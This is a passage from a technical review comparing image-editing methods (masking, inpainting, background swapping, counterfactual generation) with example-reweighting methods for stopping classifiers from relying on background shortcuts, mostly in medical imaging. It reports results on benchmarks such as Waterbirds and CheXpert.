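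The edits that removed drains may also have left parts of the tube visible. In the classifier trained on the most biased data, adding a drain raised the score by 0.22 on average, while removing one lowered it by only 0.04. This classifier's AUC was 0.98 on images with the usual pairing and 0.65 on balanced ones, so it relied heavily on drains, and removing one should have made a bigger difference. Weng and colleagues suggest adding such edited images to the training data but didn't test this, and partly erased drains would be a poor basis for it.

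### Repainting everything outside the region

Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *MaskMedPaint*, tried the more ambitious edit of repainting the whole background. They assume that a hospital has plenty of labelled images from one source and about 100 unlabelled images from the place where it will use the classifier (the target). The method has three steps:

1. **Learn the classes.** Train Stable Diffusion further on the labelled images, with the diagnosis in the text prompt.
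2. **Learn the new background.** Remove the region of interest from the target images, fill the hole with a separate inpainting program, and train the diffusion model on the results. The prompt contains a made-up word that comes to stand for the style of the target images.
3. **Repaint.** Keep the region of interest in each labelled image and let the model paint the rest, using a prompt with both the diagnosis and the made-up word. Then train the classifier on the original and repainted images together.

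For skin images, Jin and colleagues built a training set in which all 228 malignant lesions had a ruler and none of the 811 benign ones did. The test set had 70 images of each of the four combinations of lesion type and ruler. The table separates the test images that match the training pairing from those that reverse it (malignant lesions without a ruler and benign ones with one). The two groups are the same size, so the last column is their simple average.

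| Training | Usual pairing | Reverse pairing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.930 | 0.146 | 0.538 |
| Masked background | 0.671 | 0.385 | 0.528 |
| Inpainted background | 0.746 | 0.344 | 0.545 |
| "Oracle" | 0.628 | 0.742 | 0.685 |

On the reverse pairing, which is the test that matters here, masking scored slightly higher than inpainting. The 95% intervals overlap (0.286 to 0.485 for masking, 0.302 to 0.386 for inpainting), so the data don't show which is better. Both did worse than guessing, which would score 0.5. The averages hardly differ between the first three rows. The edits made the classifiers less dependent on rulers, but not noticeably better at telling malignant lesions from benign ones. The oracle did better, but it trained on a larger set with 1,031 real images of the reverse pairing.

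Repainting often failed to add or remove the ruler, which explains part of the disappointing result. Jin and colleagues trained a separate classifier to detect rulers and found that repainting had added them to only 39.3% of the benign images and removed them from only 46.9% of the malignant ones. The original images, in which the presence of a ruler always matched the diagnosis, also stayed in the training set.

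The X-ray experiment tested a change of hospital rather than a single known shortcut. The classifiers were trained on 1,408 images from a Boston hospital and tested on recognising four conditions, or the absence of any finding, in images from the NIH. The AUC on the NIH images was 0.490 without treatment, 0.459 with masking and 0.546 with inpainting. Inpainting was the best of the seven methods tested, and its interval (0.537 to 0.554) was above the chance level of 0.5, but a classifier this weak is of no use to a doctor. Mixing training images, which requires no generative model, reached 0.524.

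Inpainting worked better on photographs. In a version of Waterbirds where every training image showed a bird on its usual background, accuracy on the reverse pairing was 0.264 without treatment, 0.310 with masking and 0.571 with inpainting. A method that instead edits the internal features of a large pretrained model reached 0.732. On wildlife photographs, where classifiers trained on night images had to identify animals by day, inpainting scored 0.333 and masking 0.174. Jin and colleagues suspect that masking deleted camouflaged animals that the segmentation program had missed.

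Jin and colleagues didn't compare any of this with reweighting. The skin and bird training sets had no counterexamples to upweight, but the roughly 100 target images in each experiment were unlabeled counterexamples. One could label them, add them to the training set and upweight them. In the Waterbirds experiment, adding 100 real target images worked about as well as adding 2,500 generated ones. Jin and colleagues recommend collecting real images where possible.

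### Borrowing real backgrounds

Swapping in real backgrounds avoids the problems of generated content. It works particularly well for heart ultrasound, where the picture is a fan shape on black, surrounded by text and measurements. In *BackMix*, Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise four standard views of the heart. During training, they cut out the fan and placed it on the surroundings of a randomly chosen image. They filled any gap with black to match the real background.

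The training set contained 14,569 images from one Boston hospital. The test data were images from that hospital and 2,565 images from a study with 18 sites in 15 countries.

| Background in training | Accuracy, same hospital | Accuracy, other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 88.7% |
| Black | 96.2% | 89.8% |
| Noise | 95.5% | 89.3% |
| Shuffled pixels | 96.6% | 89.9% |
| Blurred | 97.2% | 87.9% |
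| Swapped | 96.9% | 92.4% |

Swapping lowered the score by 0.8 points at the original hospital, as expected if the text there had been helping the network, and raised it by 3.7 points elsewhere. This is better evidence than a test on artificially biased data because the test images came from different hospitals and scanners. Bransby and colleagues attribute the weaker results for black and noise backgrounds to the mismatch between training images with those backgrounds and ordinary test images. A hospital that also blanked the background when using the model would avoid that mismatch, so the table shows the advantage of swapping only for people who don't want to blank the background at that stage.

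Swapping also needed few masks. With masks for just 5% of the training images, about 730, accuracy at the other sites was 90.8%. Bransby and colleagues then gave the swapped images more weight in the loss. If a fraction f of the images have swapped backgrounds, the weights are

swapped image: 1 + λ(1 − f)  
other image: 1 − λf

With f = 0.05 and λ = 1, each swapped image has a weight of 1.95 and each remaining image has a weight of 0.95, so the average weight stays at 1. This weighting raised accuracy to 91.4%, which suggests that editing and reweighting can work together. But changing which images were masked also changed accuracy by about half a point, so the extra gain from the weights is uncertain.

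Few medical images are this easy to separate into foreground and background. Lungs pasted into another patient's chest wouldn't line up with the ribs or the heart, and a mole pasted onto different skin would have a visible edge. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* extends background swapping to everyday photographs by learning the objects' outlines from a limited number of labelled patches.

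### Pairs that differ in one part

Editing the background and editing the object teach complementary lessons. If only the background changes, the prediction should stay the same. If only the object changes, the prediction should change with it. A training loss can include both:

loss = error(x, y) + λ₁ · error(x with a new background, y) + λ₂ · error(x with a new object, y′)

Here y is the original label and y′ is the label of the new object. People sometimes call the second term factual, because the label is still true, and the third counterfactual. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) is an early example of using both kinds of image, and Weng and colleagues list it as a successful use of edited data.

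The most thorough recent attempt to apply the first lesson is *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, July 2026). Its method automatically outlines the object in each photograph, then uses a diffusion model, FLUX.1-Fill, to paint four new backgrounds around it. For Waterbirds, the prompts specify an ocean, a lake, a mountain and a forest, so every bird appears on both land and water. The method supplements the 56 real pictures of waterbirds on land with up to about 2,100 painted ones. It discards any picture in which it can no longer detect the bird.

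Before the network learns any labels, it learns to match pictures of the same bird:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σₙ exp(sim(z, zₙ)/τ) ]

The vectors z and z⁺ are what the network produces for one bird on two backgrounds, and the zₙ are the vectors for every picture in the batch except the one that gave z, so they include z⁺. "Sim" measures similarity, and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the vectors for the same bird are more alike than those for different birds, so the network has to encode the bird rather than the background. It then learns the labels, first with equal weight for each group and then with Group DRO.

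The new method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training. But DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on balanced data, reached 92.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The two methods were also practically equal on NICO++ (87.4% and 87.3%). On MetaShift, which has cats and dogs in different surroundings, the new method led 81.7% to 72.8%.

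There is no sign that the painted backgrounds helped without the matching stage. When Yadav and colleagues skipped that stage and trained with Group DRO on the painted images, worst-group accuracy was 89.6%, compared with the 91.6% they list for ordinary Group DRO without painted images. The two figures come from different training setups, so the painted images may not have done any harm. Removing the lower learning rates for the early layers reduced accuracy more than skipping the matching stage did, to 85.8%.

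Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, made the opposite edit. They kept the background and replaced the bird, turning a landbird in a forest into a waterbird in a forest. Their diffusion model adds noise only to the object:

z_t = (1 − M) · z₀ + M · (√ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε)

In this formula, M is 1 on the object and z₀ is the compressed image. Unlike RePaint, this method leaves the rest of the image free of noise throughout.

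The edits often failed, so Yazdan Parast and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to check them. They rejected a new image if the classifier still gave the old label a high probability, or if the repainted area contributed too little to its prediction of the new label. This removed more than a third of the bird images. It also removed 299 of 400 attempts to turn dogs into cats, because many of the dogs were tiny or not in the picture. Without this check, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.0% to 91.3%.

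The method reached 93.0% when it first learned what each class looks like from 30 example images. Its accuracy was 89.9% with 20 examples and 90.3% with 40. Yadav and colleagues list the same method at 88.4%. Differences of one or two points between methods on this benchmark therefore don't mean much.

In medicine, the natural way to change the object is to erase the disease. Garcia and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on healthy mammograms, then used it to paint healthy tissue over the marked lesions in abnormal ones. This gave them 1,410 new healthy images to add to a training set of 16,000. Each new image has the same breast, scanner and corner marks as its original, but the opposite label. A classifier can't tell the two apart by their background, so in principle such pairs counter any background shortcut, including unknown ones.

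The edited images were fairly convincing. A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 edited and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which was which, and gave the edited ones only slightly lower scores. Other radiologists found the fills less realistic when the lesion was large. That is a concern for repainting whole backgrounds, which are usually much larger than a lesion.

The effect on the classifiers was small. In the four that Garcia and colleagues tested, the share of abnormal mammograms detected rose by 0.6 to 4.6 percentage points. But three of the four also produced more false alarms, so part of the gain came from calling more images abnormal. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 20%, the gains were 0.6 to 1.3 points, and the AUC barely changed. The training and test images came from the same collection, so the pairs might help more on images from another hospital.

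## The case for reweighting the examples, and how it fares against editing the images

Reweighting leaves the images unchanged and makes mistakes on some of them, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain, count more during training. Nobody has to outline the lungs, so a bad outline can't cut off the diseased part, and no generator can add tissue that the patient doesn't have.

Reweighting can also deal with shortcuts that affect the whole image. Hospitals stain tissue slides differently, so slides from one hospital may look pink and slides from another purple. If one hospital mainly treats cancer patients, the colour of its slides predicts cancer. Blanking or repainting the area around the tumour doesn't help, because the tumour has that colour too. The overall contrast of an X-ray can't be removed this way either. Reweighting only requires knowing which hospital or scanner each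 image came from.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use microscope images with a shortcut that masking failed to remove. The images show ovarian follicles, the sacs in which egg cells mature, and the task is to tell resting follicles from growing ones by the layers of cells around the egg. About 80% of the growing follicles are large, compared with 17% of the resting ones, so a network can use size as a shortcut. A mask covers the tissue around each follicle but doesn't hide the follicle's size. An ordinary network classified only 48.1% of the images in its worst group correctly.

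### Weights for the Waterbirds groups

The simplest method gives every group the same total weight:

loss = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ · errorᵢ, with wᵢ = n / (G · n_g)

Here n is the number of training images, G is the number of groups, and n_g is the number of images in image i's group. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images in four groups, so each group should have a total weight of 4,795 / 4, or about 1,199.

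| Group | Images | Weight per image |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.13 |

Misclassifying a waterbird on land therefore counts about 62 times as much as misclassifying a landbird on land. Drawing images from the rare groups more often has the same effect on average, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues point out in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). One could also discard images until every group is as small as the smallest, but that would leave only 224 of the 4,795 images.

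An empty group has no weight, because the formula would divide by zero. Without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, a network could classify every training image correctly using only the background, whatever the weights.

Even 56 images may be too few. A large network can memorise them, which brings their training error so close to zero that multiplying it by 21 has little effect. The network can then keep using the background for every other image.

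Group DRO doesn't fix the weights in advance. It looks for the network parameters θ that make the worst group's error as small as possible:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

L_g is the average error on group g. In practice, each training step uses all the groups, and a group's weight grows while its error is high. The weights therefore depend on how hard a group is, as well as how small. Memorisation is a problem here too, so Sagawa and colleagues combined the method with early stopping and a strong penalty on large parameters. They also proposed replacing L_g with

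L_g + C / √n_g

where C is a constant. The added term is 0.134·C for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.017·C for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This gives small groups extra priority, since a network tends to do worse on new images from a group when it has seen few examples. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that an ordinary network has already learned to recognise the birds but relies too heavily on the background. The last layer of a network turns a list of features, h(x), into a score for each class:

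scores = W · h(x) + b

DFR first trains the whole network normally. It then freezes the layers that produce h(x) and fits a new W and b on a small set with equal numbers from each group, ideally images that the network hasn't seen. This is quick, and only the small set needs group labels. DFR assumes that h(x) already captures the real signs of each class, which is sometimes true. The network that Kina and Petersen rescaled had learned real signs of pneumothorax despite its reliance on drains.

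Hill and colleagues investigated why retraining the last layer sometimes helped even when the new images seemed as unbalanced as the old ones. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 1:20 to 1:1, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly helped only when its images were better balanced than the original ones, which suggests that the gain came mostly from a larger share of counterexamples rather than from a special property of the last layer. This partly explains the earlier results, because researchers often take the retraining images for Waterbirds from its validation set, which is more balanced than the training set.

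DFR can also only turn whole features up or down, which is a problem if one feature responds to both the object and the background. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this with images that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph. The correct label depends on the photograph, but the digit also predicts it in training. They swapped one part at a time for the same part of another image and measured how much the network's output changed:

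reliance on photograph = change from swapping photograph / (change from swapping photograph + change from swapping digit)

This averaged 69.9% for an ordinary network, 81.6% after DFR, and 95.6% for a network trained on data without the shortcut. Many features responded to both the digit and the photograph, so DFR couldn't suppress the digit without losing information about the photograph.

Much of this mixing happens near the end of the network, where it takes the map of where each feature occurs in the image and averages it into a single number. Chew and Wang replaced this with a weighted average whose weights depend on the image, and trained it together with a new last layer on balanced data. Reliance on the photograph rose to 95.2%. In effect, the method learns a soft mask inside the network. But it still needs balanced data, and real images rarely separate as cleanly as a digit and a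 photograph.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses the mistakes of one model as a substitute for group labels. It trains a weak first model, finds the training images that this model gets wrong, and gives them λ times as much weight when training a second model:

loss = Σ error on images the first model got right + λ · Σ error on images it got wrong

If the first model relies on the background, many of its mistakes will be counterexamples. But others will be images with incorrect labels, which Waterbirds is known to contain, and JTT gives those more weight too. JTT also still needs group labels for a small validation set.

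Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) applies a similar idea to the last layer. It retrains that layer on images the network hasn't seen, with weights proportional to

β · exp(−γ · p̂)

Here p̂ is the probability that the first model gave to the correct label, β compensates for differences in class size, and γ controls how much the mistakes matter. With γ = 5, an image with p̂ = 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one from the same class with p̂ = 0.9.

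### Eight counterexamples per group

Earlier tests of DFR and Group DRO often had hundreds of images in the rare groups. Delzer and Bender tested both methods with far fewer. For four of their five datasets, they used 800 training images with eight in each rare group, and 200 validation images with two in each. They made a symmetric and an asymmetric version of each of these four datasets. In the symmetric version, 98% of the images in each class had the usual pairing. In the asymmetric version, only one class had this 98% majority, and the other was split evenly.

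The shortcuts were the brightness of the background behind a small square, the opacity of a watermark on photographs of smiling faces, gender in a test of hair colour, and the stain colour on slides from Camelyon17, a public collection of breast cancer images. The fifth dataset, the follicle images, had more counterexamples, with 93 training images in the smallest group.

The study also tested Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which edits images. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, propose it as an alternative to reweighting, and they make three objections to methods such as DFR:

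- Group labels are often unavailable.
- A few images can't represent all the variety in a group, however much weight they have.
- Several shortcuts at once divide the data into ever smaller groups. With two classes and five yes-or-no shortcuts, there are already 64 groups.

CFKD uses a diffusion model to edit each image until the classifier changes its prediction. A teacher who knows the subject then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If the diffusion model has turned a blond woman into a blond man, for example, the hair is still blond, so the classifier must have been using gender. The edited image goes into the training set with its original label. The method can create counterexamples even if the data contain none.

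The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images, using correct group labels for DFR and Group DRO.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
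| Blond hair, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
| Tissue slides, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Tissue slides, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

CFKD did better than both reweighting methods on all the squares and faces datasets, but not on any of the medical ones. On the asymmetric tissue slides it did worse than no correction, while Group DRO raised the accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender looked at the edited slides and couldn't tell what had gone wrong, which is a drawback of generated images in a specialist field. The medical results are less favourable to reweighting if one averages over the four groups instead. CFKD then beats Group DRO on the symmetric slides, 78.7% to 72.6%, and narrowly beats DFR on the follicles, 83.9% to 82.7%. The follicle test set has only about 150 images, so small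 differences there could be due to one or two follicles.

Neither approach was tested under ideal conditions. DFR had to reuse the original training images because there were too few to hold any back. In most cases, the network classified all 32 of them correctly, which left almost no error to correct. The follicle network hadn't memorised its 372 retraining images, and DFR did well there. Group DRO started from a network that already relied on the shortcut, instead of training a new one. CFKD had a very good teacher, a second network trained on balanced data, which a hospital with eight counterexamples wouldn't have. Bender helped to develop CFKD, so this isn't an independent test of it.

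The results depend heavily on the group labels. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heat maps of the image areas the network relied on. This worked well for the squares but failed completely for blond hair. In one version of the tissue slides, the clustering picked out images with a black bar across them instead of separating the two stain colours. With automatic labels on the asymmetric slides, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected network's. DFR's fell only from 60.5% to 57.5%.

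The tiny validation sets also made it easy to choose a poor model by chance, because accuracy on a group with two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This affects any method that requires a lot of tuning.

### Chest devices and rulers

Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting on larger medical datasets in *SpurCon*. They took X-rays with a pneumothorax and X-rays with no finding from CheXpert, and treated any visible medical device as the shortcut. A device appeared in about 98% of the training images with a pneumothorax and about 2% of those without. The training set had 27,403 images, and inverse-frequency weights come to about 28 for a pneumothorax without a device and 0.5 for one with a device. They also used images of skin lesions with and without a ruler from ISIC 2020.

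To get the group labels, they labelled only 10 images per group by hand in each dataset and used a large pretrained model to extract features from each image. They averaged the features separately for images with and without a device, then gave every other image the label of the average it was closer to.

Their own method, SpurCon, trains a small network on top of the pretrained features. It uses a matching loss like that of Yadav and colleagues, but with different weights for different pairs of images:

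loss for image i = −Σₖ (αₖ / |Pₖ|) · Σ_{p in Pₖ} log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, z_p)/τ) / Σₐ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₐ)/τ) ]

The z's are feature vectors, and the sum over a covers every other image in the batch. The sets Pₖ contain images with the same diagnosis as image i. Images of the same patient get a weight α of 4 if they differ in the shortcut and 2 if they don't, while images of other patients get 1. Two X-rays of one patient's collapsed lung, taken before and after a doctor inserts a drain, should therefore end up with very similar features. A simple classifier then makes the diagnosis, with inverse-frequency weights for the medical images.

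The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Same classifier, weighted | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| JTT | 84.5% | 57.3% | 51.0% |
| DFR | 82.2% | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| SpurCon | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because only the example weights differ. JTT and DFR used a different, smaller network, so their lower scores on the medical images may have little to do with how they weight the data.

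On CheXpert, reweighting doubled worst-group accuracy and raised the AUC from 0.690 to 0.888, even though many group labels were wrong. The training and validation sets contained 690 pneumothoraces without a device, but the automatic method found only 307, so it must have mislabelled at least 383. SpurCon added just two points beyond reweighting. These results are good evidence that plain reweighting can work on medical images when there are a few hundred counterexamples and a strong pretrained model to provide the features.

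The skin results are weaker evidence about shortcuts. The simple classifier's average accuracy was 98.2%, the same as calling every lesion benign. That explains the zero in its worst group even if the classifier ignored rulers. Rulers appeared in 24% of the malignant images and 13% of the benign ones. Weighting made the classifier call more lesions malignant, but its AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.835, so it didn't get better at distinguishing malignant lesions from benign ones. The smallest test group also had only 27 images.

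To test how much label errors matter on the skin images, Nadir and colleagues changed 20% of the automatic group labels. SpurCon's worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 54.7%, below that of the weighted classifier with the original labels.

### Reweighting against background swapping

Roder and Schweighofer compared reweighting directly with background swapping in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, published in June 2026. Their method, AutoBackSwap, works like this for Waterbirds:

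1. A person divides each of 287 training images into a 16 × 16 grid and marks the squares that contain part of the bird. This took one person a little over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these images to find the bird in all the others.
3. The program makes two masks for each image. A tight one cuts out the bird with as little background as possible, and a looser one removes all of the bird from the background.
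4. An inpainting network fills the hole in the background.
5. During training, the program picks a bird, then picks one of the two classes at random and takes a background from an image of that class. It resizes, shifts and rotates the bird before pasting it in.

Nobody has to label the backgrounds. Most landbird photographs show land and most waterbird photographs show water, so choosing the class at random gives each bird drawn about an even chance of appearing on either background.

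Roder and Schweighofer trained each method on the full Waterbirds data and on a version without the 240 counterexamples. The baselines included Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's 2021 method, which trains on both factual and counterfactual images, and CORAL, which is designed to make a network's features statistically similar across backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

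| Method | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% (93.6%) | 33.4% (68.4%) |
| Ordinary training, heavy augmentation | 74.3% (87.4%) | 15.9% (61.5%) |
| DFR | 90.7% (94.3%) | 15.1% (60.1%) |
| AFR | 78.6% (88.5%) | 22.2% (64.2%) |
| Group DRO | 82.2% (94.8%) | 27.6% (65.3%) |
| CORAL | 78.4% (93.6%) | 22.0% (65.0%) |
| Chang, Adam and Goldenberg | 85.7% (95.7%) | 79.1% (91.4%) |
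| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% (95.0%) | 92.2% (95.1%) |

With counterexamples, AutoBackSwap led DFR by 2.3 points, which isn't much on this benchmark. Without them, AutoBackSwap's score barely fell, while DFR's dropped from 90.7% to 15.1%. When each class has only one background, balancing the groups is the same as balancing the classes, so nothing in the retraining makes the new last layer rely on the bird rather than the background. The reweighting methods also did worse than ordinary training, and the reason for that is less clear. One possible reason is that Roder and Schweighofer tuned all the methods on the data with counterexamples and reused those settings without them.

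The test was repeated with a vision transformer, again without new tuning. Without counterexamples, AutoBackSwap reached 89.8%, but the method of Chang, Adam and Goldenberg fell to 45.5%. Their method may be less reliable because it also trains on the original images, where the background still predicts the label.

General-purpose models can be used without further training, but they also performed poorly on Waterbirds. CLIP, which matches images to text, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background.

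### Dogs and vehicles

The second benchmark, Spawrious, consists of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as a beach or snow. In its one-to-one versions, each breed has its own background in 90% of its training images and shares one background with the other breeds in the remaining 10%. The test images show the breeds on each other's backgrounds. In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds in training and the other two share another pair, and the test images swap the pairs. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

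| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, medium | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.1 | 34.5 | 71.7 | 81.1 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 45.2 | 64.5 | 75.8 | 49.8 | 39.1 |
| AFR | 83.8 | 31.7 | 54.7 | 71.4 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.9 | 54.9 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| CORAL | 91.3 | 43.0 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 54.0 | 49.8 |
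| Chang, Adam and Goldenberg | 93.3 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 77.8 | 66.7 |
| AutoBackSwap | 88.9 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 64.3 |
| CLIP, no training | 79.6 | 90.3 | 79.6 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 79.9 |

In the easy one-to-one version, Group DRO beat AutoBackSwap by three points, and AutoBackSwap did no better than ordinary training. Reweighting can make use of the shared background, and Group DRO also came close to AutoBackSwap in the hard version.

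The many-to-many versions show that reweighting can fail even when no group is rare. Each breed appears equally often on its two backgrounds, so the existing groups are the same size and inverse-frequency weights would all be 1. The background still narrows the answer to two breeds. The data lack the other combinations of breed and background, which only the editing methods can supply. Group DRO did worse than ordinary training in all three versions.

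Roder and Schweighofer also generated 4,096 vehicle pictures, with four vehicle types in four settings, arranged like the many-to-many dog pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5% for ordinary training, 9.2% for DFR, 4.8% for Group DRO and 0.1% for AFR. AutoBackSwap reached 87.2% with its own detector and 90.1% with precise masks, while the method of Chang, Adam and Goldenberg reached 87.5%.

### How good the fill and the masks need to be

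On Waterbirds, the inpainting network gave a worst-group accuracy only about two points higher than simpler fills, such as scrambled pixels or the average colour of the remaining background. Plain grey and random noise did worst. The fill covers only the hole where the old bird was, and the new bird may cover part of that, so we can't infer from this result how realistic a fill has to be when it replaces a whole background.

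The masks mattered more. Dividing the images into 8 × 8 squares instead of 16 × 16 substantially lowered worst-group accuracy, however many images had labels. Roder and Schweighofer also compared two kinds of labelling error. Marking every square that contained even one pixel of the bird did little harm. Marking only the squares that lay entirely inside the bird lowered accuracy sharply, presumably because the cut-outs lost parts of the bird that help to identify it. This is worrying for medical use because lung masks tend to leave out parts of the lung in severe pneumonia.

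The choice of backgrounds mattered less. Without counterexamples, drawing backgrounds at random from all the training images gave 91.7%, compared with 92.2% using the true background labels. A person can therefore use the method without knowing what the shortcut is, as long as it lies in the background.

### How fair the comparison is

Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, to decide when to stop training every method except AFR. This puts Group DRO at a disadvantage, because someone who has group labels for training would normally also use them to decide when to stop. Group DRO scored 82.2% on the full Waterbirds data, well below the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list. Group labels still had some influence, because Roder and Schweighofer considered worst-group accuracy when choosing settings such as the learning rate.

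A better stopping rule might erase AutoBackSwap's small lead on the full data, but it is unlikely to close the 77-point gap when there are no counterexamples. The reweighting method in Yang's experiments also failed in that case.

The methods also used different information. AutoBackSwap had 287 hand-labelled images, and the method of Chang, Adam and Goldenberg had a precise mask for every image. DFR and Group DRO had group labels, which are of little use when half the groups are empty. It might be fairer to compare four hours of marking birds with four hours of looking for photographs of waterbirds on land. Given how much a few real images helped in the Waterbirds test by Jin and colleagues, collecting counterexamples could well be the better choice where they exist.

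The choice of test images also favours swapping. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, so its test images look much like the ones AutoBackSwap makes for training. The dog and vehicle pictures don't have this problem, but a diffusion model generated them, and each has a clear object that a program can cut out. For these two datasets, the labels for training the detector also came from a large segmentation model instead of a person. None of the tests used medical images, which are seldom so easy to cut apart and recombine. Roder and Schweighofer warn that AutoBackSwap doesn't address shortcuts within the object, so it wouldn't stop a model from relying on the stain colour of a tumour.

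### What each method requires

The table lists what each method needs in its usual form. All of them also need at least a few real counterexamples to test on, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the method has worked.

| Method | Masks for training | Group labels | Counterexamples for training | Generator | Mask at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | For every image, usually from a segmentation program | No | No | No | Usually |
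| Inpainting | For every edited image, around the artefact or the region of interest | No | No | Yes, or simple interpolation for small gaps | No |
| Swapping | For some images, by hand or from a trained detector | No, but they can guide the choice of backgrounds | No, but the backgrounds must vary | Optional | No |
| Reweighting | No | Yes for Group DRO and DFR; for validation only with JTT | Yes | No | No |

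## The case for keeping the background

Some of the evidence may lie in the background, because the region of interest is only where experts expect to find it. If so, removing the background by masking, inpainting or swapping lowers accuracy. Assuming that the background holds no evidence can also make a sound model seem to rely on a shortcut. For example, a model may still detect enlarged hearts after the lungs are blanked out, but the heart is still in the picture, and a radiology resident who read such images for Sourget and colleagues also recognised an enlarged heart.

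### Three kinds of background signal

Some of what a model finds in the background is a sign of the disease. When the mask covers only the lungs, for example, the background includes the heart. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) points out that redness and pigmentation around a skin lesion can help with the diagnosis, and that isolating the lesion from the surrounding skin doesn't always improve accuracy.

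Other background features are useful context. The heart looks larger on an X-ray if the beam enters through the patient's chest, as it usually does for patients in bed, than if it enters through the back. A model can allow for this if the image shows how the patient is positioned. Context can be predictive even without the image. Sourget and colleagues gave a simple classifier only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view, and it reached an AUC of 0.77 for an enlarged heart and 0.60 for pneumonia.

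Other background cues, such as a hospital's marker, are true confounders with no medical connection to the disease. In *Does medical specialization of VLMs enhance discriminative power?* (2026), vision-language models grouped breast ultrasound images by the text printed on them, and a classifier built on their features focused on the words "Breast" and "Axilla" (armpit). Models with medical training did this as much as the others.

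A mask can't separate these kinds of signal because it selects pixels by location, while the difference depends on why a feature is associated with the label. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) defines causal features as those that determine the diagnosis, like the cloudy patches of pneumonia, and spurious features as products of bias in the data, like metal tokens in the corner of an X-ray. Neither definition depends on location. The heart and the metal token both lie outside a lung mask, so blanking the area outside the mask removes both.

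A patient's position in a chest X-ray can be both useful context and a confounder. A model might use it to correct the apparent size of the heart, or just as a hint that the patient is ill, since staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses AI agents to judge the features that a model has learned from chest X-rays, and instructs them to treat positioning as spurious, along with other findings that merely tend to accompany a pneumothorax.

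Useful background information can be mistaken for a shortcut. *Beyond Classification* (2026) fed a network breast ultrasound images with only the lesion or only the background visible, then measured how well the network's features separated the diagnoses, using a score with a maximum of 1. The background scored 0.631, the lesion 0.250 and the whole image 0.751. The paper treats this as evidence of a shortcut. It may be one, but the background would also include any dark shadow behind the lesion, which is a recognised warning sign of cancer.

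### Glaucoma with the optic disc hidden

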